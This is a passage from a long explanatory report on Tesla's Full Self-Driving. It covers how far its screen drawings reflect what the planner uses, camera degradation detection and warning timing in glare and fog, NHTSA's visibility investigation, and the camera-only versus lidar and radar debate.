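| Edges hidden, squares merged 2 by 2 | 1,500 | 48.2% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, squares merged 4 by 4 | 375 | 57.4% | 1.43 m |
| Edges hidden, squares merged 5 by 5 | 240 | 40.9% | 1.73 m |

The second row is an upstream deletion test. After the planner had finished training, the researchers hid the outer squares of its input, and it drove better. It must have been using those squares in a way that hurt its driving. Plots of the planner's attention showed strong peaks in distant regions that were often hidden from view or irrelevant. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the planner had memorised visual landmarks from the training routes and was using them to choose its actions. The path error in the last column barely reflected any of this until the coarsest setting.

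Earlier research found that a finer grid gives better detections. If that also holds here, a finer grid could make the drawn boxes steadier but the driving worse, because a detector needs precise local detail while a planner has to pick out a few relevant things from the whole scene. All of this comes from a simulator, where landmarks may repeat more than they do on real streets.

In GGDriver, each candidate path attends to the parts of the camera images that the car would drive through, about 8 of 64 image patches on average. Sun and colleagues added this step to three planners, one of which used a bird's-eye-view grid trained with perception labels, and all three improved. Attending to the same number of random patches didn't help, and attending to every patch was worse than attending to those along the path. So even a planner with a supervised grid was missing useful evidence in the images,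 and boxes decoded from that grid would probably have missed some of it too.

### What Tesla has said about its display

Tesla used to present the screen as a view into the software. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk*, recorded before the company moved to end-to-end driving, Musk said that someone who knew nothing about computer vision could look at the screen and "see if the car knows what's going on". He said his own development version showed debugging information that would confuse most people. InsideEVs described the more detailed "mind of car" view in version 9 of the FSD beta as a way for occupants to watch what the vehicle "sees". According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Update FSD Visualizations*, Musk later promised a rendering that would better represent what the networks see. The article described the display at the time as mainly a debugging aid.

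Tesla is more guarded in its current owner's manual. In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter, it describes a visualisation of the road and of detected vehicles, pedestrians, kerbs and bicycles. It warns that the picture "may not be a holistic representation" of what the software takes into account, and that FSD uses camera data the visualisation may leave out. An older edition for the Cybertruck contains the same warning, and also mentions a blue line for the driving path and messages that announce an intended action, such as creeping forward for a better view at a junction.

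The warning says that the car may respond to things that are not on the screen, which fits the case of unexplained braking. It does not mention that the car may fail to respond to things that are on the screen.

The manual also makes the stronger claim that highlighted objects are priorities that FSD is "actively controlling for". A deletion test could check this causal claim. If it is true, removing a highlighted car from the images should change the plan. Tesla does not explain how the software chooses what to highlight. A head could have learned to mark the objects that influence the plan, or a simple rule could mark whatever is close to the planned path. With the simple rule, the highlight would usually be right, because nearby objects usually matter, but it would be wrong when the planner overlooked one.

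Elluswamy says in his talks that the driving network can also output readable results such as vehicles and road boundaries. In 2025 he said that only the control actions matter in the car and "everything else is auxiliary", though the extra outputs can help the network predict the right actions. In February 2026 he described probes that engineers attach to the network to check whether it understands its surroundings. Engineers can use such outputs during training and detach them in the car, or keep them for debugging.

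These remarks fit the parallel design best, because if engineers can detach an output without affecting the driving, the planner does not depend on it. The remarks do not establish where the drawing in a customer's car comes from. Objects appear on the screen during every drive, so some part of the software must be producing them. It could be a head of the driving network that Tesla leaves attached, or a smaller network kept for the display. If it is a head, the drawing shares features with the planner, and glitches in the drawing give some information about those features. If it is a separate network, only faults in the camera images would disturb both the drawing and the planner.

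Elluswamy also said that engineers can ask the model in plain language why it made a decision. Like a drawn box, the answer may not reflect what the planner used. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations based on a driving system's intermediate outputs from "declarative" ones, which are fluent descriptions with no such basis. A network can learn to produce "I slowed for the cyclist" because people usually slow for cyclists, regardless of what caused the planner to slow the car.

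Tesla has not published how camera data reaches the screen, what cutoffs and smoothing the display applies, or the results of any deletion test. Its end-to-end system also changes with each software version, so a finding about one version might not hold for the next.

The US regulator, NHTSA, may get some of this for individual crashes. In request 9 of its letter of 2 July 2026, which concerns crashes in poor visibility, it asked Tesla, as separate items, for vehicle video with and without annotations, simulated recreations of what the in-car display would have shown, and renderings of the planned path with the relevant road users. It also asked for the FSD version and firmware in each car, which are needed to recreate the display faithfully.

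Comparing the annotations, the display and the path rendering could distinguish failures that look alike in a crash report. Suppose the annotations come from the network's own outputs, and a car had stopped ahead. If the car is missing from all three, perception probably lost it. If the annotations and the display include it but the planned path runs through it, the fault lies closer to the planner. If only the display includes it, the rendering software may have kept an old track.

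The path rendering also has a weakness, because a person or program must decide which road users are relevant. If Tesla's software adds them from an auxiliary head, a car's appearance next to the path does not establish that the planner took the car into account.

### What people infer from an explanation

A supervising driver needs to know what is around the car and what the car is about to do. Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for understanding a situation and how it will develop. The on-screen drawing of the scene helps most with the surroundings, which the driver can also check through the windscreen. The car's next move is harder to judge, and a driver who overestimates the system will step in too late. This over-reliance can result from trust that was reasonable on most earlier drives.

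Kenny and the researchers from MIT and Motional tested whether CW-Net's explanations helped people predict a car's behaviour. Safety drivers on the test track predicted it more accurately with the explanations. A larger online simulation study, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, found a significant improvement among people without special training.

The cyclist test also shows how a driver can gain experience and still hold a wrong belief. The car stopped at every approach, which fit the driver's theory that the planner was responding to the cyclist equally as well as the true explanation, that emergency braking made up for a bad plan. More practice would only have made the driver more confident in the wrong explanation. According to MIT News, once the driver knew that the planner was not set up to detect the cyclist, the sensible response was to slow down or take over earlier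 in similar situations.

The results do not transfer directly to a Tesla. CW-Net gives short statements about the planner's reasons and forces the planner to use the concepts it reports, whereas a drawing of the street does not guarantee that the planner uses what is drawn. The planner was also an experimental version with known gaps, so explanations may have had more to reveal than they would in a polished system. Participants predicted behaviour in selected situations rather than supervising an ordinary commute, where attention drifts and the screen can draw it away from the road.

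Tesla's manual warns drivers in capitals never to assume when or where FSD will stop or continue at a junction, and says its behaviour may look inconsistent to them. Yet the same page says that highlighted objects are the ones the car is controlling for, which encourages drivers to predict how it will respond to each one. An experiment could measure the highlights' effect by comparing how well FSD owners anticipate the car's next move, and how quickly they intervene, with the highlights on, off, and deliberately wrong for some objects.

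## Detecting that the cameras cannot see, and warning the driver

An empty lane on the dashboard screen can mean that the road ahead is clear or that the cameras cannot make out a car stopped there. The detector produces the same empty list in both cases.

Degradation detection is software meant to notice when the cameras can no longer see well enough for driving, and to warn the driver. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator has been investigating whether Tesla's version does this in time.

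### Why an empty list is not evidence of an empty road

Confidence scores cannot show that the cameras are blinded, because a detector scores only the objects it finds. Software can treat a car scored 0.35 with caution, but a car that glare hides completely usually produces no detection, and so no low score to trigger a warning.

Degradation detection, like tracking, needs p, the probability that the detector would find an object if one were there. A tracker needs p only where it expects an object, but degradation detection needs it for the whole stretch of road the car is about to cover.

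Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vehicle is standing within the next 100 metres of motorway. In clear weather, if the probability p of detecting such a vehicle is 0.99, an empty list of detected objects cuts that chance to about 1 in 100,000. In glare, with p at 0.1, the chance is still about 1 in 1,100, so the empty list gives the planner almost no information. If the planner drives on anyway, it is relying on a value of p that nobody has measured.

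The value of p also varies with the object and its place in the image. A lorry may be easy to detect where a pedestrian is not, fog lowers p more for distant objects, and glare may lower it in only one patch of the image. But a warning to the driver is either on or off, so engineers have to reduce all these values to a single yes or no.

### A threshold with two costs

A degradation detector is a classifier that scores how impaired the view is and raises an alert when the score crosses a threshold. If it misses an impairment, the driver gets no warning. A false alarm may make the car brake for no reason, and a driver who gets many false alarms learns to ignore the alert.

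False alarms can easily outnumber correct warnings because impaired views are rare. Suppose the cameras are too impaired to drive by in one of every 1,000 ten-second stretches. The table applies invented error rates to a million stretches of a fleet's driving, about 2,800 hours.

| Alert threshold | Impaired stretches caught | Missed | False alarms | Driving time per false alarm | Alerts that are correct |
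|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 9,990 | 17 minutes | 9% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 999 | 2.8 hours | 49% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 100 | 28 hours | 89% |

With the low threshold, the detector misses only ten impaired stretches, but ten out of eleven alerts are wrong. Raising the threshold gives drivers good reason to believe each alert, but the detector then misses one impaired stretch in five. Misses and false alarms have to be counted separately, because a detector that never raised an alert would still be correct 99.9% of the time.

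How high to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed an inquiry into sudden deceleration on 2 July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard. The inquiry covered unexpected braking in general, not visibility alarms, but if needless braking rarely hurts anyone, there is a stronger case for accepting more of it to reduce misses.

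### How software can judge the view

Some signs that a camera cannot see are simple to measure, such as the number of saturated pixels or the contrast in the part of the image where the road should be. Neither measure is enough alone. An unlit road at night has little contrast even through a clean lens, and a bright sky can saturate a third of the picture without hiding anything on the ground.

Dirt on the glass can be detected more reliably, because it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it. *WoodScape* (Yogamani et al., 2019), a driving dataset filmed with fisheye cameras, has labels that separate clean areas of the lens from transparent, semi-transparent and opaque dirt. A network trained on such labels can identify which part of a camera's view is obscured. Glare is harder to learn this way because it looks different from one camera to the next.

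Fog is the one condition for which a single image can yield a distance. Hautière and colleagues (2006) worked out how in *Automatic fog detection and estimation of visibility distance through use of an onboard camera*. On a flat road, a point that appears v pixels below the horizon lies at distance

d = f · H / v,

where f is the focal length in pixels and H is the height of the camera. In fog, the road's brightness, plotted row by row up the image, follows an S-shaped curve. Koschmieder's law puts the bend in that curve, the point where its second derivative is zero, at the row where β · d = 2, β being the extinction coefficient. Visibility is about 3 / β, so

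visibility = 1.5 × the distance of that row.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the bend is 10.5 pixels below the horizon when visibility is 200 metres, and 19 pixels below when it is 109 metres, a figure used later. An uncorrected camera pitch of a tenth of a degree shifts the image by 1.7 pixels, so the 200-metre estimate could come out anywhere from 170 to 240 metres, and the 109-metre one from 100 to 120. That is accurate enough for a warning with some margin built in.

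The method assumes daylight, uniform fog and a view of the road surface, which queued traffic can block. It does not work for a veil that forms in the windscreen.

The driving network's tracking history can also help detect a blinded camera. If the software has tracked a car ahead for ten seconds and the track vanishes while the picture around it turns pale, the camera has more likely been blinded than the lane has emptied. This doesn't help on a clear road that leads to a stationary vehicle the network has never detected.

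Engineers can measure p more directly by driving test cars that also carry lidar. Unless fog has weakened the lidar too, any frame in which lidar finds a vehicle and the camera network misses it is an example of a degraded view. A detector trained on these frames learns when the network fails, rather than when the picture looks bad to a person.

### How early the warning has to come

At 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about another 64 metres (v² / 2a = 900 / 14), so the car needs about 109 metres to stop. Once visibility is shorter than that, neither the driver nor the software can stop in time for a stationary vehicle that comes into view, so a useful warning has to arrive before then.

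A reaction time of 1.5 seconds suits a driver who is already watching the road with a foot near the brake. Taking over from automation usually takes longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was 4.6 seconds when the drivers were monitoring the system and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine, and the slowest took more than 25 seconds.

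| Time until the driver acts | Distance covered in that time | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s, alert driver | 45 m | 109 m |
| 2.7 s, average of 129 studies | 82 m | 146 m |
| 4.6 s, monitoring, no urgency | 137 m | 201 m |
| 6.1 s, reading, no urgency | 182 m | 246 m |

The simulator drivers were in no hurry, so the last two rows probably overstate the delay in a real emergency. They are a better estimate for a quiet visual alert, which does not convey urgency.

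A late warning does little to help. Suppose a car is heading for a stationary vehicle at 30 metres a second and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the alert comes one second before impact, the car crashes before the driver can react. An alert two seconds before impact leaves 15 metres for braking, which cuts the impact speed only from 108 to 95 kilometres an hour. Three seconds of warning cuts it to about 59. The driver needs a little over 3.6 seconds of warning to avoid the crash.

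The car can gain some of this time itself by braking gently from the moment of the alert. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the driver takes 4.6 seconds to act, it will have slowed to 16 metres per second by then and will stop in 125 metres instead of 201. But every false alarm will also slow the car on a motorway, perhaps with a lorry close behind.

Delays in the software also reduce this margin. A detector may sensibly wait for a full second of bad frames to avoid false alarms, but the car travels 30 metres in that time. The wait is acceptable in fog that thickens gradually. But when a car rounds a bend into a low sun, the view can go from good to useless in a few frames, and measuring the current image cannot predict this. Software could in principle warn the driver before the bend, because the sun's position is known for any place and time and a navigation map gives the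 direction of the road.

All of these figures apply only if the driver is able to respond. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in an earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. The agency linked these 211 crashes to disengaged drivers meeting situations the system could not handle. In an e-mail to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs the agency's defects office, objected to a feature that might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

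The value of a warning also depends on what the driver can see without it. In fog, a driver knows that visibility is poor but may assume that the car sees better. When the fault is in the camera itself, the view through the windscreen can stay clear, and the driver is unlikely to learn of the problem without an alert. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes one such fault, condensation between a Tesla camera's lens and its outer cover, which the software sometimes fails to detect.

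### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

The Standing General Order requires US carmakers to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance in use. Four such reports prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. In each, a Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another reportedly injured someone. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars.

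In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent on 5 November, NHTSA asked for the number of visibility alerts on each crash drive and the time between the last alert and the crash. It also raised a concern that drivers might not know they were responsible for deciding where and when FSD is fit to drive.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars from model years 2016 to 2026. The agency now counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. It learned of seven from crash reports or the media and two from Tesla. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

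In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before impact, or both. Tesla's answers also revealed "additional crashes" in similar surroundings, where the warning came too late or not at all. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not say how many there were, or whether they include the five added to the original four.

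In 2024 NHTSA defined the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had redefined it as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla could therefore remedy the newer alleged defect by warning drivers earlier, without improving FSD's perception in glare. NHTSA is still interested in perception, but its first concern is now whether the car can detect when the driver needs to take over.

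Tesla built its degradation detection when it began removing radar in mid-2021. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to the regulator seven months later, on 27 June 2024. It started work on an update to the detection the next day, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had received the update, or when.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, and it did not claim even a possible effect on the other six. An alert that arrives a second earlier also affects a crash, so Tesla's wording does not mean that the update would have prevented the three.

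### The letter of 2 July 2026

NHTSA's next questions went into more detail about how the software decides. They covered two versions of the classifier, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, the agency asked for the size of the training, validation and test data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the threshold, and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. These are the numbers needed to fill in the threshold table above with real data. The agency also asked whether Tesla had changed the thresholds because of its photon-counting work. A company that trusts its cameras more in glare might set the warning to come later.

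NHTSA also asked about the opposite error, false detections in poor visibility and the braking or slowing they cause. It requested details of every change since 1 April 2023 meant to reduce them, and of any trade-offs, including changes in the rate of misses. If Tesla raised a threshold because owners disliked needless slowing, that could also have made the system miss more of the conditions that matter. NHTSA does not say in the letter that this happened, but the period it asked about includes the fatal crash.

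In 2024 Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asked for the reasons and for any study of the effect on drivers. Whether the change was reasonable depends on the false-alarm rate, which Tesla has not published. If most alerts are false, a red message with a chime teaches drivers to ignore such warnings, and a quieter one keeps the loud signal for emergencies. However, the evidence on takeovers supports keeping the chime. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a visual signal alone, and a driver looking out of a side window will hear a chime but may not see a yellow message.

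NHTSA asked for separate figures for how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, when it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. It also asked whether the car brakes or steers as FSD disengages. At motorway speed, the car travels another 15 metres for every half-second these steps take.

The most informative request may be the one for detection distances in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If Tesla has measured how far away FSD can detect a vehicle in direct sunlight, anyone with that figure could compare it with the 109 metres a car needs to stop from 30 metres a second. If the detection distance is shorter, a car travelling at that speed should already have slowed down or warned the driver. If Tesla has never measured it, it has no firm basis for choosing when to warn the driver.

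NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each overstates what FSD can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to a driver who asked about texting at the wheel. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to take a yellow message seriously. NHTSA noted that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in.

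The letter has 24 requests, including one for material on an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to answer. The penalties for not doing so are up to $27,874 a day and about $139 million in all, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

On 5 August Tesla asked for more time on eight requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) records that the agency agreed the next day. The new deadline was 23 September. The delayed answers include the crash-by-crash data, the history of changes to the system, the list of driver alerts, and the work on false braking. The original deadline still applied to the classifier's error counts, the system's timing, the change from red to yellow, and the mileage figures.

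That memo appears to be the latest public step in the case. Engineering analyses usually take up to 18 months, according to Electrek, so this one would end around September 2027. They normally lead either to a closed case or to pressure for a recall. For a software fault, a recall can be an over-the-air update.

### What Tesla has answered

Tesla has given the regulator long answers but has told the public very little. It submitted its first response on 18 December 2024 and asked the agency to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity". Tesla argued that the material explains how FSD works in reduced visibility and how the company investigates crashes, so competitors could use it to improve their own systems and "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A month earlier, Tesla had made the same request for slides describing potential changes to FSD, which came from a meeting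 with the agency.

In August 2025, NHTSA recorded in its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) that Tesla had requested confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version existed. Tesla requested the same protection for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on eight more in March 2026. The investigators have therefore looked at more incidents than the nine they count, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the others involved poor visibility.

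A court has since backed part of this position. In a Washington Post lawsuit seeking Tesla safety records, a federal judge held in April 2026 that crash narratives and the hardware and software version in each car are confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that NHTSA had shown harm from releasing data on the operational design domain, the conditions a system is designed to handle.

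The secrecy over software versions hurts outside analysis most, because without them no outsider can separate crashes before the update to degradation detection from those after it, which is the obvious way to find out whether the update worked. Tesla has a fair claim to protect the design of its networks, but it is harder to see what a competitor would gain from knowing the number of seconds between an alert and a crash.

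Most of what is known about Tesla's view comes from NHTSA's summaries. Besides the finding on three of the nine crashes, NHTSA reports that Tesla described limits in its data and labels that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with the system engaged. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### What nine crashes can and cannot show

The nine crashes are good evidence that the failure exists. No statistics are needed to show that a system has failed if it gives no warning in sun glare on a public road while the driver is relying on it. Several of the crashes also followed the same sequence, which makes a one-off cause unlikely.

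Crash files are much less useful for estimating how often the failure happens. They contain mostly cases in which the warning did not work, because a driver who gets a good warning usually does not crash. Suppose FSD meets 10,000 episodes of blinding glare and warns the driver in time in 9,900 of them. If one in 10,000 warned episodes and one in ten unwarned episodes end in a crash, about one crash will follow a good warning and ten will happen without a timely warning. An investigator who reads all eleven files would find that the warning failed in ten, although it worked in 99% of the glare episodes.

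The same reasoning applies to Tesla's figure of three in nine. With only nine cases, a 95% confidence interval around that share runs from about 8% to 70%. The old version had also failed in all nine, so these cases cannot show whether the new version misses episodes that the old one would have caught.

Nine crashes do not show that FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in poor visibility, because nobody has published how often Teslas crash per mile in such conditions, either under FSD or driven by hand. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of glare and fog would be one every 1.1 million miles, while nine in a billion miles would be one every 111 million. The FSD rate would have to be compared with the rate for people driving similar cars on similar roads, with the sun equally low.

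The crash count is uncertain, and the known errors mostly make it too low. Besides the labelling problem, NHTSA found that many of Tesla's crash reports arrived several months or more after the crash, and it opened an audit of them (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Any count taken today is therefore missing some recent crashes. A larger total would not be enough on its own. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes involving Tesla driver assistance in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal, but that figure does not separate FSD from Autopilot or foggy days from clear ones.

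In its July letter, NHTSA asked for some of the data needed to calculate a rate. It requested monthly mileage since July 2024, split between FSD, Autopilot, other assistance modes and manual driving, but not mileage by visibility. Tesla could estimate that by counting the miles on which its failsafe detected a degraded view, but this would leave out the miles on which the failsafe missed one. Tesla could get a fairer count by matching each car's recorded position and time against weather records and the angle of the sun, for both FSD and manual driving.

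## Whether cameras alone are enough

Tesla has defended its choice of sensors since at least April 2019 by arguing that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and a neural network. At the company's Autonomy Day that month, Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, told the audience that they had all driven there by sight. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he said, as quoted in Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*.

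"Cameras are enough" can mean that a camera-only car could drive safely, or that the camera-only cars now on the road do. The comparison with human drivers is relevant only to the first claim. Tests and crash records are needed to judge the second.

### The argument step by step

Karpathy and Elon Musk have made the case in pieces over several years. Put together, it runs like this:

1. People drive by sight, and engineers design signs, traffic lights and lane markings for sight.
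2. Cameras see at least as well as eyes.
3. A neural network can extract from the images whatever a brain extracts.
4. Radar and lidar add cost and conflicting data.
5. So cameras are enough, and a car is better off without the other sensors.

The claims about eyes, cameras and networks could at best show that a car can drive as well as a person. Musk goes further and says that radar and lidar make a car less safe. This second claim depends entirely on the one about conflicting data.

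### Eyes, visors and raindrops

Miller objects that drivers also hear sirens and feel the tyres lose grip. This objection is weak, because deaf people drive and Tesla's network takes in sound and the car's own motion as well as video.

More importantly, people crash in glare and fog too. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, accepts that human drivers are a "proof of existence" for driving by sight. In a talk reported in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026), he called cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he said that for a car that must be far safer than a person, weak sensing makes safety gains level off "way too early".

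Suppose that ten of every 100 crashes happen because the driver could not see, and the other 90 because of distraction, drinking or bad judgement. Software that sees no better than people do, but never makes the other mistakes, would still have those ten crashes. It would be ten times as safe as a person, and further training would not improve it. That is an excellent result if the standard is the average driver, but a poor one if radar would have prevented eight of the ten. The true share of crashes caused by not seeing is uncertain, and so is the level of safety at which camera-only software would stop improving.

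Resolution is not, in principle, an obstacle to driving with cameras alone. A person with normal sight resolves detail of about one-sixtieth of a degree at the centre of vision, equivalent to 60 pixels per degree. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels has only about 17, but a longer lens on a sensor 2,900 pixels wide would match the eye across a 45-degree view. A car can also carry several cameras that cover all directions at once, which a driver cannot do.

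The camera's position is a harder problem to fix. A raindrop five millimetres wide on the windscreen covers less than half a degree of the view for a driver 70 centimetres away, but it covers or blurs nearly ten degrees for a camera three centimetres behind the glass. A dazzled driver can also lower the visor, squint or lean to one side, while the camera is fixed in place. Electrek (2026) reports that Dolgov showed an extreme case, in which a Waymo caught a tree branch that its wipers could not clear and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

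Better cameras address part of this problem. Waymo (2026) describes a 17-megapixel camera that has its own cleaning system and can pick out details in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at it. This is the company's account of its own product, but it illustrates that whether cameras see as well as eyes depends on the camera.

Tesla's Hardware 3 shows that the comparison with people settles little about a particular car. Tesla installed this set of computers and cameras from early 2019 to early 2023, and Karpathy's remark about lasers applied to those cars as well as to any later ones. In April 2026, Musk acknowledged that millions of Hardware 3 cars cannot drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026).

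### What a network can extract

In 2021 Karpathy said the "big question" was whether artificial networks could recover depth and speed from video as people do, and that Tesla's internal answer was an unequivocal yes. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), Tesla trained on a million ten-second videos containing six billion labelled objects. Large networks that were too slow to run in a car produced the labels after the drive, when they could use later frames as well as earlier ones. Radar readings and human reviewers helped to check the results, so radar contributed to training the network that replaced it.

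Camera networks still lag well behind lidar in judging distance, but BeyondSight's results suggest that better labels and memory can help them keep track of hidden objects. No known principle prevents a network from eventually interpreting the same picture as well as a brain does.

Neither a neural network nor a brain can interpret visual information that its camera or eye failed to capture. People cope with blinding sun largely by remembering the car ahead, looking for its shadow and slowing down. A camera-only car needs those abilities as well as good vision.

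### What lidar and radar add, and where they fail

Lidar supplies its own light, and a filter in front of its detector blocks most other wavelengths, so a low sun adds some noise and shortens its range but does not wash out the whole scene. Radar uses radio waves, so glare does not affect it. Both also work in the dark. Electrek describes night-time examples from Waymo in which people climb over a concrete barrier onto a road and children chase dogs across an unlit street. The people are clearly visible in the lidar data, but the camera images are nearly useless. Fortune (2025) reports a similar presentation in which a Waymo responded to pedestrians its cameras had not picked up. Waymo chose these clips, so they show that such cases exist but not how common they are.

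Fog is much harder on lidar. Suppose a lidar can just detect a dark car 200 metres away in clear air. The returning signal weakens with the square of the distance, and fog also weakens the pulse on the way out and on the way back. The greatest distance R at which the lidar detects the car in fog then satisfies

(200 / R)² · exp(−2βR) = 1,

where β is again about 3 divided by the visibility. With 200 metres of visibility, R is about 70 metres. With 50 metres of visibility, it is about 31. Both are well short of the 109 metres needed to stop from 30 metres a second, so a car with this lidar would have to slow down in either fog. Dust scatters laser light too, and can return false echoes.

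Fog barely affects radar, because radar waves are about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of the droplets. Dust has little effect either. Miller describes how Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, carried radar that could detect metal obstacles when dust hid them from its cameras and lidar.

Radar measures direction poorly. Its beam width, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. A 77-gigahertz radar with a ten-centimetre antenna has a beam about 2.2 degrees wide, which spans 3.9 metres at a distance of 100 metres. This is wider than a lane, so a single echo may not show whether a stopped car is in the lane or on the hard shoulder. Many older units also measured height poorly or not at all. A bridge, a metal sign and a stationary lorry all approach at the car's own speed, so the radar cannot distinguish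 them by speed. Engineers therefore had to choose between cars that braked for bridges and cars that ignored some stopped vehicles.

Two crashes in Florida show that fitting a radar is not enough. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white lorries crossing the road. Miller attributes both to vision systems that failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. But Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars in those years, so the way it used radar also failed to prevent the crashes. Newer imaging radars have many more antenna elements and also measure height, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

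### When two sensors disagree

According to Electrek (2025), Musk wrote in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", and asked which sensor wins when they disagree with the cameras. Suppose that in glare the camera misses 50% of cars and the radar misses 10%, and that the misses are independent. Suppose also that when the lane is empty, the camera reports a car 1% of the time and the radar 2%.

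| Rule for raising an alarm | Cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 50% | 1% |
| Radar alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either sensor reports a car | 5% | about 3% |
| Both sensors report a car | 55% | 0.02% |

Accepting a report from either sensor cuts misses to a tenth of the camera's but triples its false alarms. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but causes more misses than the camera alone. Musk is right that a second sensor has a real drawback, since a fixed rule for combining the reports increases either false alarms or misses.

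This result assumes that the camera and radar fail independently, but it does not depend heavily on that assumption. Even if the radar failed only on cars that the camera also missed, the two together would miss 10%, a fifth of what the camera misses alone. There is little reason to expect the failures to coincide, because glare hides cars for optical reasons, while radar misses them for geometrical ones.

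When the sensors disagree, software can also do better than a fixed rule by weighing each report according to how reliable that sensor is in the current conditions. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a vehicle is standing in the lane, and the radar reports one but the camera does not. With the error rates above, the radar's report multiplies the odds by 45. In clear weather, when the camera misses only 1% of vehicles, the lack of a camera detection divides the odds by about 99, and the chance drops to about 1 in 2,200. In glare, the lack of a detection only halves the odds, and the chance rises to about 1 in 45. That is a good reason to slow down and check again, but it does not justify an emergency stop.

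Software that overrates the camera in glare will mishandle lost tracks, and it will also discard correct radar reports. Repeated radar reports are weaker evidence than they appear, because a bridge produces the same false return in every frame.

An extra sensor can make a real system worse if engineers calibrate the sensors badly or train the network on too few examples of sensors disagreeing, whereas an ideal system would never do worse because it could ignore the sensor. Musk's claim may therefore be true of a particular radar and a particular way of combining it with cameras, though it does not follow that adding sensors reduces safety in general. He also said that contention is why Waymos "can't drive on highways", but by February 2026 Waymo was reporting driverless service on a growing network of freeways.

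Futurism's *Black Pots and Kettles* reports that Musk later promoted a post blaming sensor fusion for Waymos blocking junctions or driving on the wrong side of the road. Those failures are real, but a car that enters the wrong lane may have measured its surroundings correctly and misunderstood the road layout, a mistake camera-only cars can also make. Blaming fusion would require evidence that the sensors disagreed just before the error.

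### Detection scores in rain and at night

*BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared a camera-only detector, a lidar-only detector and its own network, which combines the two in a shared bird's-eye-view map, on the nuScenes driving scenes. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP) of each.

| Detector | Sensors | Sunny | Rain | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | cameras | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.135 |
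| CenterPoint | lidar | 0.629 | 0.592 | 0.628 | 0.354 |
| BEVFusion | cameras and lidar | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.685 | 0.428 |

At night the camera detector lost 60% of its daytime score, the lidar detector 44% and the combined detector 38%. Combining the sensors helped in every condition, most of all in rain, where lidar alone got worse. If conflict between sensors were a serious problem for a trained network, the combined detector should have scored below the lidar detector in at least one condition.

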